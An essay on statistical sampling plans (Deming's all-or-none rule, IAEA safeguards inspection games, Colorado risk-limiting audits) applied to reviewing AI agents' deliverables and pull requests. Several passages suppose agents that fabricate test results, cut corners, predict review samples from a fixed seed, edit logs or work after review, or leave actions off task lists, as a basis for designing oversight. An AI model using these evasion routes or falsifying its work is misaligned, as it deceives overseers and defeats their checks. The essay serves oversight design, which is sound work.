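Some inspections destroy the items they test. Testing whether seeds germinate uses them up, for example, so the buyer cares only about the seeds that are left. In *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) examined whether ISO's plans for isolated lots protect such a buyer. They found that the hypergeometric distribution can't describe the risk. It assumes a fixed number of defective items in the whole lot, but the number in the remainder depends on how many the sample happened to remove.

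They instead used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possible number of defective items, called the prior, and updates it with the sample result. Their prior treats every number from zero to the whole lot as equally likely. With a limiting quality of 2%, the worst case among ISO's zero-defect plans is a sample of 50 from a lot of 90. Forty items remain, so a single defective item among them would make the remainder 2.5% defective, which is over the limit. If the sample has no defective items, the chance that the remainder has at least one is 40/91, or 44%. ISO designed its plans to keep the consumer's risk at about 10% for the whole lot rather than for the remainder.

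The same calculation applies to agent work whenever reviewers correct the defects they find. If the company's sample of 50 is clean, there is a 38% chance that at least 2% of the 450 unread items are defective. Lowering that chance to 10% would take a clean sample of 124. These figures depend heavily on the prior, which treats an entirely defective lot as being as likely as a perfect one. If the company were certain that each item had an independent 1% chance of being defective, the 38% would instead be about 4%, and looking at the sample wouldn't change it. Any claim about the unread items in a particular lot therefore relies on an assumption about how lots vary.

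### Deming's all-or-none rule

According to Puntel's thesis *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (1995), Deming gave Mood's theorem a prominent place in a 1950 book on sampling. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains Deming's alternative to sampling, as given in his later book *Out of the Crisis*. The rule compares k₁, the cost of inspecting one item, with k₂, the cost of letting a defective one through. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if the average defect rate p is below k₁/k₂, and inspecting everything is cheapest if p is above it.

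Suppose a review costs the company $40 and an escaped defect costs it $2,000. The threshold is 40/2,000, or 2%. Reviewing all 500 items costs $20,000. Reviewing none costs $10,000 in escaped defects if 1% of the items are defective, and $50,000 if 5% are. Reviewing a sample of 50 and releasing the rest costs $11,000 at 1% defective and $47,000 at 5%, so sampling is never the cheapest choice. Each review costs $40 and saves p × $2,000 on average. This comparison is the same for every item, because reviewing some items gives no new information about the others.

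Deming's own examples fall on both sides of the threshold. A television maker was spending 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, although only 0.015% were defective and each bad one cost $30 to repair. The defect rate was far below the 1% threshold, so testing the 60 circuits in each set wasted almost $18. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The error rate of 0.1% was above the 0.05% threshold, so the best policy was to check every transaction.

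The rule assumes that a later test will catch every defective part and that replacements are available. An agent's bad support reply may never be discovered, so k₂ has to be an estimate of the average harm. The average also hides large differences between items. If a pull request could cause $400,000 of damage, its threshold would be 0.01%, which is a reason to check all such requests even if ordinary replies go out unread. A company that can review only 50 items a day may be unable to follow the rule, because at a 5% defect rate it would have to cut its output to 50 items a day.

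### Replies from defenders of sampling

Deming's rule requires a known, stable defect rate. Puntel objects that a company has to inspect items to learn the rate, and then keep inspecting in case it changes. Deming's supporters accept much of this. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is under statistical control, meaning its defect rate varies no more than chance would explain. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, pointed out in 1985 that the rule assumes the process is continuously monitored with control charts and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. In several of the factory cases he analyzed, the process never became good enough to stop inspecting everything.

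For the company whose lots are 1% or 8% defective, sampling is cheaper than either of Deming's choices. Its average defect rate is 1.7%, below the 2% threshold, so under Deming's rule it would inspect nothing. Escaped defects would then cost an average of $17,000 per lot, while reading everything would cost $20,000. Using the plan (50, 1) and reading the rest of every lot that fails would cost an average of about $13,100. This assumes that reviewers catch every defect and that the company can find enough reviewers to read the lots that fail. The plan would require an average of about 128 reviews per lot.

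Hald had made the same point about factories. If a process never went wrong, a producer whose normal quality was good enough should accept every lot without inspection. Sampling protects against occasional bad lots. Puntel likewise describes it as a defense for times when a reliable supplier has problems or a carrier damages the goods. Puntel also argues that Mood's theorem counts equally against control charts, because they rely on samples too, but this argument is weaker. A control chart is meant to detect a change in p, and a sample carries information about p. The theorem only rules out using a sample to draw conclusions about the rest of the lot when p is already known.

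Cost estimates are another weak point. Puntel notes that the same analyst can reach completely different results by counting slightly different costs, and that analysts who lack good data may overestimate k₂, which makes full inspection look necessary. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's formula but observes that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of k₂ and is hard to quantify.

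Baudin nevertheless sides with Deming when quality is very high. In one example, a supplier has delivered a million parts with only three defects, a record that agent fleets rarely match. It now sends another 1,000. If its process hasn't changed, the new lot has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 of the parts and finding them all good raises that to only 99.7%. A defect in the lot would be strong evidence that the process had changed, and Baudin would inspect everything until the supplier fixed the problem.

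### When reviewers sample whole sessions

Clustered defects are a problem when reviewers choose groups of items instead of individual ones. Reading ten pull requests from one agent session may be quicker than reading ten from different sessions, because the reviewer learns the context only once. Canadian food inspectors faced a similar choice. *Two-Stage Acceptance Sampling by Attributes* (Dunnett and Hopkins, 1952) explains that finding and opening a box of dried fruit or nuts cost many times as much as inspecting one piece, so inspectors wanted to examine many pieces from few boxes. But defects could be concentrated in certain boxes, which made the results vary more than the binomial formula predicts.

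A quantity called the design effect measures the loss of information. Let m be the number of items reviewed per session, and let ρ be the correlation between two items from the same session. If ρ is 0, items from one session are no more alike than items from different sessions. If ρ is 1, every session is entirely good or entirely bad. Counting each defective item as 1 and each good item as 0, the variance of one item is p(1 − p). The variance of the total for a session is the sum of m such variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ × p(1 − p). It is therefore larger than the variance for m independent items by the factor

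design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the company reviews ten items from each of five sessions and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so its 50 reviews estimate the defect rate about as precisely as nine independent reviews would. Reviewing two items from each of 25 sessions lowers the design effect to 1.5, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 33 independent reviews.

The effect on acceptance can be just as large. Suppose the lot of 500 consists of 50 sessions with ten items each, and two sessions are entirely defective, so the lot is 4% defective. Reviewers who draw a simple random sample of 50 items and allow at most one defect accept the lot 39% of the time, whether or not the defects are clustered. If they instead pick five sessions at random and read all 50 items in them, they accept the lot whenever they miss both bad sessions, which happens 81% of the time.

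Reviewing the first 50 items of the day is even riskier, because if a supplier updates the model at noon, the sample cannot include any of the affected items.

### From inspected lots to later ones

Conclusions about lots that nobody sampled also depend on how defects arise. Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) calls judging a finished lot an "enumerative" problem and judging the process behind it an "analytic" one. Even a full inspection of last week's product can't settle an analytic problem, because it leaves next week's product uncertain.

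Variation between days makes pooled reviews less precise, even when the long-run average is steady. For the company whose lots are 1% or 8% defective, the correlation between two items in the same lot is only about 0.026, but with 50 reviews per lot the design effect is about 2.3. Three thousand reviews from sixty lots therefore estimate the long-run defect rate about as precisely as 1,300 independent ones. A formula that treated all 3,000 as independent would give limits that were too narrow.

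The design effect can't account for a change that hasn't happened yet. Deming wrote that no statistical method can extrapolate beyond the conditions of a test, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject. In one of his examples, two years of tests on a railway that carried iron ore showed little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. The finding was useful for planning because the engineers and accountants were confident that conditions would stay much the same. A company that skips inspecting some lots because of last month's reviews needs similar grounds for confidence.

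### Errors from one document layout

Clustering also makes it harder to find the cause of a defect. In Prove AI's example, a firm receives 40,000 invoices in a quarter and reviews 200 of them. Three are wrong, and all three use the same supplier's layout. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, or 600 invoices. If the firm drew the sample at random, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate over many repeated samples, however the errors were clustered. Because the sample contains only three errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

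The average doesn't show where the errors are, though. Suppose the agent misreads all 600 invoices with that layout and makes no other mistakes. A manager who saw only the 1.5% figure might order a larger random sample, when it would be more useful to correct those 600 invoices and fix the way the agent reads that layout. If the agent instead misread every invoice in a layout with only 40, a random sample of 200 would have an 18% chance of including any of them, and doubling the sample would raise the chance to only 33%.

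Stratified sampling is better suited to this problem. The firm divides the invoices by layout into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. If there are 100 layouts, it can review two invoices from each, for the same total of 200, and it is certain to find any layout that the agent always misreads. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight each layout's error rate by that layout's share of all invoices. If the review finds only two errors, both from a layout with 600 of the 40,000 invoices, the weighted estimate is the correct 1.5%, while the unweighted estimate is 1%.

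Two reviews per layout are much less likely to catch occasional errors. If the agent misreads 5% of the invoices in a layout, both reviews will be clean 90% of the time. The firm also has to guess in advance which differences matter. Deming advised people planning comparisons to use their knowledge of the subject to choose groups that might respond differently. For agents, those groups could be document layouts, model versions, tools or types of task. Strata based on layout would do little to expose an error that depends on invoice length.

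Coverage can also fall in one group without much change in the overall figure. Prove AI notes that a firm reviewing 0.5% of its invoices might review 20% of those above $50,000 and about 0.05% of the small ones, where layouts vary most and agents tend to make more mistakes. If small invoices increase by 30% and the number of reviews stays the same, coverage of that group falls by 23%.

Recording when the agent produced each sampled item can also help. Deming pointed out that averages and variances discard the order of the results, and recommended plotting the results in sequence. Four errors scattered over a month give the same monthly rate as four errors in the two days after a model update, but a plot would show the second group clustered after the update, so the firm would know to investigate it.

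## Nuclear safeguards: sampling when the inspected party may cheat

A producer who cheats can choose how many items to falsify, and how badly, to avoid detection, whereas errors from a misread layout or a faulty update occur regardless of the inspection. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) warned that the inspected party may tamper with the items before the inspector draws a sample.

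The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the possibility that a state will cheat. Its safeguards work is to verify that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year.

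### Checking a declared inventory

The operator of a nuclear facility gives inspectors an itemized list of its material, such as each container of uranium and the amount it holds. The IAEA groups similar items into strata so that it can sample them effectively, according to its safeguards glossary. Inspectors measure a random sample of items and compare the results with the operator's figures. If a difference exceeds a threshold, they investigate the item further (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019, *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*).

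Many differences have innocent causes, such as recording mistakes. But for planning purposes, the IAEA's statistical manual (1982) assumes that every misstatement is deliberate and hides a diversion, the removal of material for some other use. It also assumes the state will choose the falsifications hardest to detect, because a plan that works against those also works against clumsier ones. Some officials and political scientists have objected to assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, replies that analysts can show that honesty is a state's best choice only by working out what the state would gain from cheating.

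The manual starts from a goal amount, the quantity of material whose disappearance the inspectors want to detect. The plan allows no defects, so a single falsified item in the sample counts as detection. That item does not prove the state cheated. The agency might respond by inspecting the whole stratum, letting the facility correct its records before another inspection, or estimating how much the discrepancy affects the facility's overall accounts.

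### How many inspections it takes to find one falsified item

Suppose that d of N items are falsified and the inspector draws n at random. The hypergeometric formula gives the exact chance of missing every falsified item, but taking the falsified items one at a time leads to a simpler formula. The first escapes inspection with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower, and so on. Treating all d probabilities as equal to the first gives a simple approximation:

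P(miss all) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᵈ

Let β be the chance of missing them all that the inspector is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so inspectors may check more items than necessary. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the excess is at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

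The table applies the formula to 1,000 items, with β = 5%.

| Falsified items among 1,000 | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

For a given number of falsified items, the chance of finding at least one depends more on the fraction inspected than on the number inspected. Finding at least one of ten falsified items in a lot of 10,000 takes about 2,589 inspections, or 26% of the lot, the same percentage as in a lot of 1,000. A sample of 50 protects large and small lots about equally well only if the defect rate is the same, and ten items are a much lower rate in the larger lot.

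The company that reviews 50 of its 500 daily deliverables has a 95% chance of catching an agent that falsifies 28 of the 500. If the agent falsifies ten, the chance is 65%.

### Rare, severe defects

Nuclear inspectors can often use small samples because a diverter has to falsify many items to obtain the goal amount. In one of the IAEA manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 items containing 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items. Inspecting 470, or about 4%, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one emptied item. If a single item held 1,500 kg, inspectors would have to check 95% of the items for the same chance of catching the diversion.

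A single piece of agent work can do unacceptable harm, so a company may be in the second position. It needs fewer reviews if it limits the damage one item can do. Suppose its agents issue 1,000 refunds a week, and it wants a 95% chance of noticing a problem that costs it $5,000. If one refund could be that large, reviewers would have to check 950. With a cap of $500 per refund, the loss would take at least ten bad refunds, and 259 reviews would be enough. With a cap of $50, it would take at least 100 bad refunds, and 30 reviews would be enough. Where no cap is possible, the company needs to be able to reverse the damage or, as with other critical defects, check every item.

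The calculation assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amount varies and the operator empties as few items as possible. An operator who can pick the fullest items needs to empty fewer of them, so the inspectors need a larger sample. The refund team could handle the same problem by putting large refunds in a separate stratum and checking more of them.

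A diverter might also spread the diversion across strata, which lowers the chance of detection in any one of them. The IAEA's fuel plant has seven strata with 67,730 items in total, and the formula requires 994 inspections. If the diverter takes 400 kg from the first stratum, 1,000 kg from the second and 100 kg from the sixth, the chances of missing the falsified items in these strata are 45%, 14% and 81%, but the chance of missing them in all three is only 4.9%. The agency makes each sample large enough to detect the whole goal amount in that stratum, so a diverter who takes a share s of that amount from a stratum escapes detection there with a probability of about β raised to the power s. The shares add up to one, so multiplying the probabilities gives about β.

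### A few large falsifications or many small ones

The diverter at the fuel plant could also take 20% of the uranium from each of 375 items instead of emptying 75. For some materials, the manual's quick test is to tip a container and feel whether its weight is about right, which would reveal an empty container but not one that is 80% full. Detecting the smaller falsification takes a precise measurement, such as weighing the container and analyzing a sample in a laboratory. Because the diverter has to falsify five times as many items, 96 precise measurements are enough for a 95% chance of detection.

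Inspectors therefore test many items quickly and a few precisely. If they used only the quick test, the diverter could keep every falsification just below the level the test detects. If they made only the 96 precise measurements, a diverter who emptied 75 items would escape detection about 55% of the time. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) extends the method to a series of increasingly sensitive instruments, each used on a smaller sample. The choice of instruments depends on the material. For spent fuel stored under water, *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes two devices that image the light the fuel gives off. The IAEA has approved both for confirming that spent fuel is present.

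A diverter could go further and take 0.125 kg from each of the 12,000 items. That is less than 1% of each item, which may be too little to stand out from ordinary measurement error. Inspectors look for this by checking whether the differences between declared and measured amounts, taken together, lean in one direction. More measurements average out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, so very small falsifications can remain undetectable however many items the inspectors measure.

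The company could divide its reviewing time in a similar way. An agent might fabricate ten of the 500 deliverables, for example by reporting tests that it never ran. A reviewer could detect this quickly by looking at the logs. Or the agent might cut corners in 50 deliverables in ways that only a careful reading would reveal. The formula requires 130 quick checks for the first case and 30 careful reviews for the second. Both would fit into the time for 50 careful reviews if a quick check took no more than about 15% as long as a careful review. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the company must decide how many small faults do as much harm as ten fabrications, while nuclear inspectors can simply add up kilograms.

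### When cheating stops paying

The sample-size formula gives the chance of detecting a state that cheats. Game theorists have also studied whether a state would choose to cheat, given that chance. In their models, called inspection games, the inspector and the inspected party each choose a strategy, taking the other's choices into account. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

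In the basic game that Avenhaus describes, honest behavior has a payoff of zero. Undetected cheating gains g, and detected cheating costs b. If the probability of detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p) × g − p × b

The expected gain from cheating falls to zero at p = g/(g + b), so removing the incentive to cheat requires a penalty b of at least (1 − p)/p times the gain g. If the company inspects 10% of items and its reviewers recognize every case of cheating, the penalty for cheating on one item must be at least nine times the gain. At a 1% inspection rate, it must be at least 99 times the gain. These figures define b as a caught cheater's net loss compared with honest work. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty at a 10% inspection rate must be at least ten times the gain.

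Relaxing inspection weakens deterrence. If skip-lot sampling inspects only two lots in five, the chance of inspecting any one item falls from 10% to 4%, and the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from nine to 24 times the gain. A producer who was honest only because of the inspections might start cheating once a good record has earned less inspection.

Repeated cheating is easier to deter. An agent that falsifies ten of the 500 deliverables has a 65% chance of being caught, so a penalty of slightly more than half its total gain is enough to deter it. A single act of cheating with a large payoff is the hardest to deter and to detect.

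### Why the inspector has to randomize

A producer who can predict which items the inspector will examine can cheat safely on the rest, so the inspector has to choose at random. Inspection games lead to the same conclusion, which Avenhaus illustrates with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket, and the checks would be a waste of money. If the inspectors then stopped, passengers would stop paying, and checks would become worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both randomize. The inspector makes passengers indifferent between paying and not paying by checking a share of them equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that would be one passenger in 20.

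Munich's rate of checks was close to the rate calculated from the model. In the model, fines would cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't truly random, because regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets.

An inspected party can also exploit the timing of inspections. In a game that Dresher introduced, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives the inspector's best strategy. With one inspection for ten days and a penalty for being caught equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/11. If the inspection remains unused, the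 probability rises to 1/10 on the second day, 1/9 on the third, and so on. After the visit, the inspected party can cheat safely for the rest of the ten days. A company can avoid this problem by drawing its sample after the day's work is finished, when an agent can no longer change its behavior in response to the reviews.

The inspector can make the inspection rate public. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits publicly to the random schedule does better than one who doesn't, because the inspected party then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. The company could likewise announce that it reviews 10% of items, provided nobody can predict which ones.

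### Limits of the model

The sample-size formula requires only the number of items and assumptions about how many are false, but the deterrence threshold also requires values for g and b. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls these political parameters. It is hard to estimate what a state would gain from a nuclear weapon or lose if inspectors caught it diverting material. Underestimating the gain sets the threshold too low. If the penalty is nine times the estimated gain but the true gain is twice the estimate, the required chance of detection rises from 10% to 18%. The model also assumes that the inspected party weighs gains against penalties, but a penalty may not matter to an AI agent.

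False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize honest behavior. If an honest party suffers a false alarm with probability α and loses f each time, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to (g + αf)/(g + b). False alarms also give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting a party that seems honest, since further checks would produce only false alarms. Avenhaus shows that honesty can be an equilibrium again if the inspector commits in advance to inspecting every time, with an announced false-alarm rate.

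Raising the penalty may not reduce cheating if the inspector can respond by inspecting less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system auditing another's work, finds that a larger penalty lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing. The rate of honest work depends only on the auditor's payoffs, because in equilibrium the auditor must be indifferent between auditing and not auditing. This is known as the paradox of penalties, and researchers have debated whether it holds in repeated games and games with more players. A company can avoid the problem by keeping its review rate fixed instead of cutting reviews whenever they seem to be finding too little.

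Practical evidence for these models is limited. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that serious applications of game theory like those in inspection are still rare. They know of no published case of customs officers using the models developed for catching smugglers at sea.

Sampling also can't detect cheating with material that the operator never presents for inspection. The IAEA manual states that safeguards do not cover such material, and it includes a scenario in which a diverter removes material after inspectors have verified it. Both problems can occur with agent work. If the company draws its sample from the agents' own list of completed tasks, an action missing from the list cannot be selected. An agent that can edit a pull request after the review can also add a fault that the reviewer never saw.

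## Election audits: fixing the record before drawing the sample

Several US states guard against incomplete lists and later tampering when they check election results. They use a risk-limiting audit, in which people compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' count. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes it as a recount that stops once there is strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the reported winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. The method works the same way whether a printing fault, a programming error or deliberate fraud made the count wrong.

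Colorado held its first statewide audit of this kind in 2017, and Texas held its first in November 2026. Sixteen states were already using the method by then, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

### One audit from start to finish

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets out the procedure, and Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) documents how the county followed it after the June 30, 2026 primary.

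The county first secures the paper ballots. Its scanners print a unique number on each ballot card, which is one sheet of a ballot. Staff store the cards in sealed containers, in the order they were scanned, and document who has custody of them. They also keep a manifest, a list of how many cards each batch contains and where the batch is stored. The rule requires this list to be independent of the voting system.

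The voting system stores its reading of the votes on each card in a cast vote record. By the tenth day after the election, the county must check that it has as many records as there are cards in the manifest, and that the records add up to the reported totals. It then computes a hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Once it sends the files and hashes to the state, the county is committed to a particular reading of each card.

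The state chooses the sample three days later. At a public meeting, people roll a ten-sided die 20 times to produce a 20-digit number called the seed. A pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a seed into a long series of random-looking numbers, then picks the cards. The state publishes the seed, so anyone with the generator and the manifests can check the selection. In Boulder, the generator picked 289 of 100,423 cards.

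Teams with members from both major parties check the seals, find the cards and enter the votes they see into the state's software, which compares their entries with the cast vote records. Boulder's teams found no discrepancies, so the audit there ended after one round. If they had found too many errors, the state would have drawn more cards and, if necessary, counted all the ballots by hand.

The audit can limit risk because a full count is possible. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out that fixed-percentage audits generally do not control the risk of confirming a wrong result. California law, for example, has long required counties to count the votes in 1% of precincts by hand.

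### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. An outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper ballots would show a different winner. Colorado used a limit of 3% for the 2026 primary, so any wrong outcome in an audited contest had at least a 97% chance of leading to a full hand count.

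As with any consumer's risk, the probability that a confirmed result is wrong depends on both the risk limit and how often the machine count gives the wrong winner. If that happens in one contest in 100, and audits of correct results always stop early, at most about 0.03% of the results confirmed without a full count are wrong.

Official explanations can blur this distinction. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs* defines the risk limit correctly, but also tells voters that after an audit there is "a high probability" that the reported winners are right. That conclusion also requires assuming that voting machines seldom report the wrong winner.

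### How many ballots to check

The sample size depends on the diluted margin, m, which is the smallest gap in votes between a winner and a loser, divided by the number of ballots cast. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, the winner has 4,000 of 10,000 ballots and the runner-up has 3,500, so m is 5%.

Misreading a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner changes the gap between them by two votes. So the reported winner can have lost only if the machines misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total. The chance that n random draws miss all of the misread ballots is at most 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 10% at 91 draws. Like the IAEA's calculation, this one assumes the errors are arranged in the way that is hardest to detect, so it also covers deliberate fraud.

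The formula that Lindeman and Stark give for a 10% risk limit requires slightly more ballots, because it allows the audit to continue after finding errors. The audit can stop after n ballots if

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one and two votes, respectively, and u₁ and u₂ are the corresponding numbers for understatements. If the sample contains no errors, a 10% margin requires 4.8/0.10 = 48 ballots and a 0.5% margin requires 4.8/0.005 = 960.

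| Diluted margin | No errors | One overstatement of one vote | One overstatement of two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 62 | 118 |
| 1% | 480 | 620 | 1,180 |
| 0.5% | 960 | 1,240 | 2,360 |

An overstatement of two votes counts heavily against the reported result because a working scanner should almost never give one candidate's vote to another. A few smaller errors are expected, since scanners sometimes miss a faint mark.

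With a 3% limit, the 4.8 becomes about 7.3. Colorado's planned samples match this figure. The Colorado Secretary of State estimated that 41 of about 1.36 million cards would be enough for the 2024 Republican presidential primary, which had a margin of 17.87%. For a Republican primary for governor with a margin of 3.74%, the estimate was 195 of about 1.07 million.

The number of ballots cast makes little difference to how many an audit needs to check. In the November 2025 audit, Larimer County (2025) checked 208 of 191,186 cards, and Montrose County (2025) checked 187 of 16,790. Their closest audited contests had similar margins, 3.6% and 3.9%.

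Auditors can check far fewer ballots when they have a machine reading for each one. Without these readings, they can only draw ballots and see whether the reported winner is ahead in the sample. For a winner with 55% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect this to take about 480 ballots, compared with 48 when auditors can compare each sampled ballot with its machine reading. At 52%, the expected numbers are 3,860 and 120.

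### What each safeguard prevents

If the cast vote records could change after the draw, someone who had falsified them could correct the 289 that Boulder was about to check and leave the other 100,134 alone. The audit would then find no errors. A hash sent to the state beforehand would expose the change. Merced County, California, provided the same safeguard in 2011 by posting readings of all 7,120 ballots on a website before the audit, so anyone could see whether the readings changed. Auditors there compared 198 ballots with the readings and found no differences. A cheater could also replace the selected ballots to match false records, so seals and custody records protect the paper.

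The seed has to be chosen after the commitment. A pseudorandom generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so anyone who knew the seed early could work out which cards officials would check, then falsify only the others. In Merced, each of the four people present contributed two digits of the seed, which made it harder for any one of them to rig the draw.

If the manifest is incomplete, even a perfectly random sample can miss a wrong outcome. In the example with 10,000 ballots, suppose another 600 ballots for the runner-up are missing from both the manifest and the machine's records. The runner-up really won by 100 votes, but every ballot the auditors can draw will match its record, however many they check. Colorado therefore keeps the manifest independent of the voting system, because the system might otherwise omit the same batch from both lists. Boulder also compared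 its count with its records of accepted ballots. It had accepted 98,943 mail ballots and 1,480 cast in person, which add up to the 100,423 cards in the manifest.

*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) notes that where voters feed their ballots straight into a scanner, making a manifest (a complete list of the ballots) is an extra step, and its cost grows with the size of the election even though the sample hardly grows.

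### Why the paper has to be trustworthy

A risk-limiting audit can correct a wrong machine count only if the paper ballots are right. If someone has replaced 600 real ballots with forged ones, even a full hand count will include the forgeries. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater".

Paper that voters mark themselves is considered the best reference, because voters may not look closely at a printout from a voting machine, and a machine that produces no paper leaves nothing to audit. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes a separate "compliance audit", which examines custody logs, physical security and the number of ballots to establish whether the paper is reliable enough to use. A risk-limiting audit also assumes that officials accepted the right ballots, so it cannot detect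 a forged signature on an envelope that they have opened and discarded.

### Colorado's results and its critics

Counties finished the audit of the June 2026 primary on July 15, and the Colorado Secretary of State announced that the audit had confirmed the count (*Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete*, 2026). Besides Boulder's 289 cards, Adams County (2026) checked 191 of 95,537 and also found no discrepancies. Voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots in the much larger November general election (Brown, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*, 2026). The audit again found no discrepancies caused by the voting system (The Denver Focal, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026).

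The state says it has not found such a discrepancy since the audits began. Mismatches occur, but according to the Colorado Secretary of State, the most common causes are audit teams fetching the wrong card or entering a vote incorrectly. Staff investigate each mismatch, including those in contests the audit did not target.

Republican representatives in six counties still refused to approve the November results. Boulder's Republicans objected that the audit covered only races with wide margins and that the county board responsible for approving the results could not verify custody, signatures or software security (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). One said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing. Boulder's county clerk called the refusal a "political stunt", and an Arapahoe County official replied that such concerns went beyond the board's job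 of verifying the count.

The complaint about margins has merit. The state chooses at least one statewide contest and one in each county, based on both how close the contests are and whether clerks can finish on time. Teams record the votes in every contest on the sampled cards, but the risk limit applies only to the chosen contests. If a contest appeared on every card and the wrong candidate was reported as winning by 0.5%, a random sample of 289 cards could miss all the errors about half the time. However, Colorado requires recounts of some very close contests.

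The complaint about software is weaker, because comparing the machine's readings with the paper can reveal a wrong count without anyone inspecting the code. Custody and signatures do need separate checks, even when the sample is clean.

Other critics object to audits that are called risk-limiting but don't meet the definition. A report publicized by CTVotersCount, a group that follows election audits, found that none of the swing-state audits it examined met the requirements. Pennsylvania, for example, audited only the state treasurer's contest in 2024, although a court settlement required risk-limiting audits of all contests.

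### Freezing and listing digital work

The company with 500 deliverables a day could follow the same order. At the end of the day, it would save a fixed version of each item and store the hashes where the agents can't change them. Git, the version-control system behind most pull requests, already identifies each saved version by a hash. The company would then list every item using records the agents don't control, such as the mail server's log of replies and the payment system's log of refunds, and check that the totals agree. Someone would roll dice to choose the 50 items for review only after these steps were finished. If the company used a script with a fixed seed instead, agents that could read the script could work out the choices in advance. The company would release only the saved versions, so that nobody could add a fault after the review. It would also have to protect the evidence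 its reviewers rely on, such as test logs, because an agent that can edit the logs can make a bad item look good. Even then, the reviewers would have nothing equivalent to the voter's own mark on paper, and would have to judge for themselves whether a reply or a code change was correct.

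## Applying a sampling plan to pull requests written by coding agents

A pull request is a proposed change to code. It contains the edited lines, a description and usually the results of automatic tests. People or programs can comment on it, approve it or request corrections. Once someone merges it, the change becomes part of the code that later work builds on. Pull requests are easier to sample than most agent work because platforms such as GitHub number each one and keep a record of its versions.

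### How much review they receive

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from open-source GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61%. Only other agents reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Even in that 16%, people did not always check the code. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, and the researchers counted brief remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as review. However, they could not count reviews in which a maintainer read a pull request and approved it without commenting.

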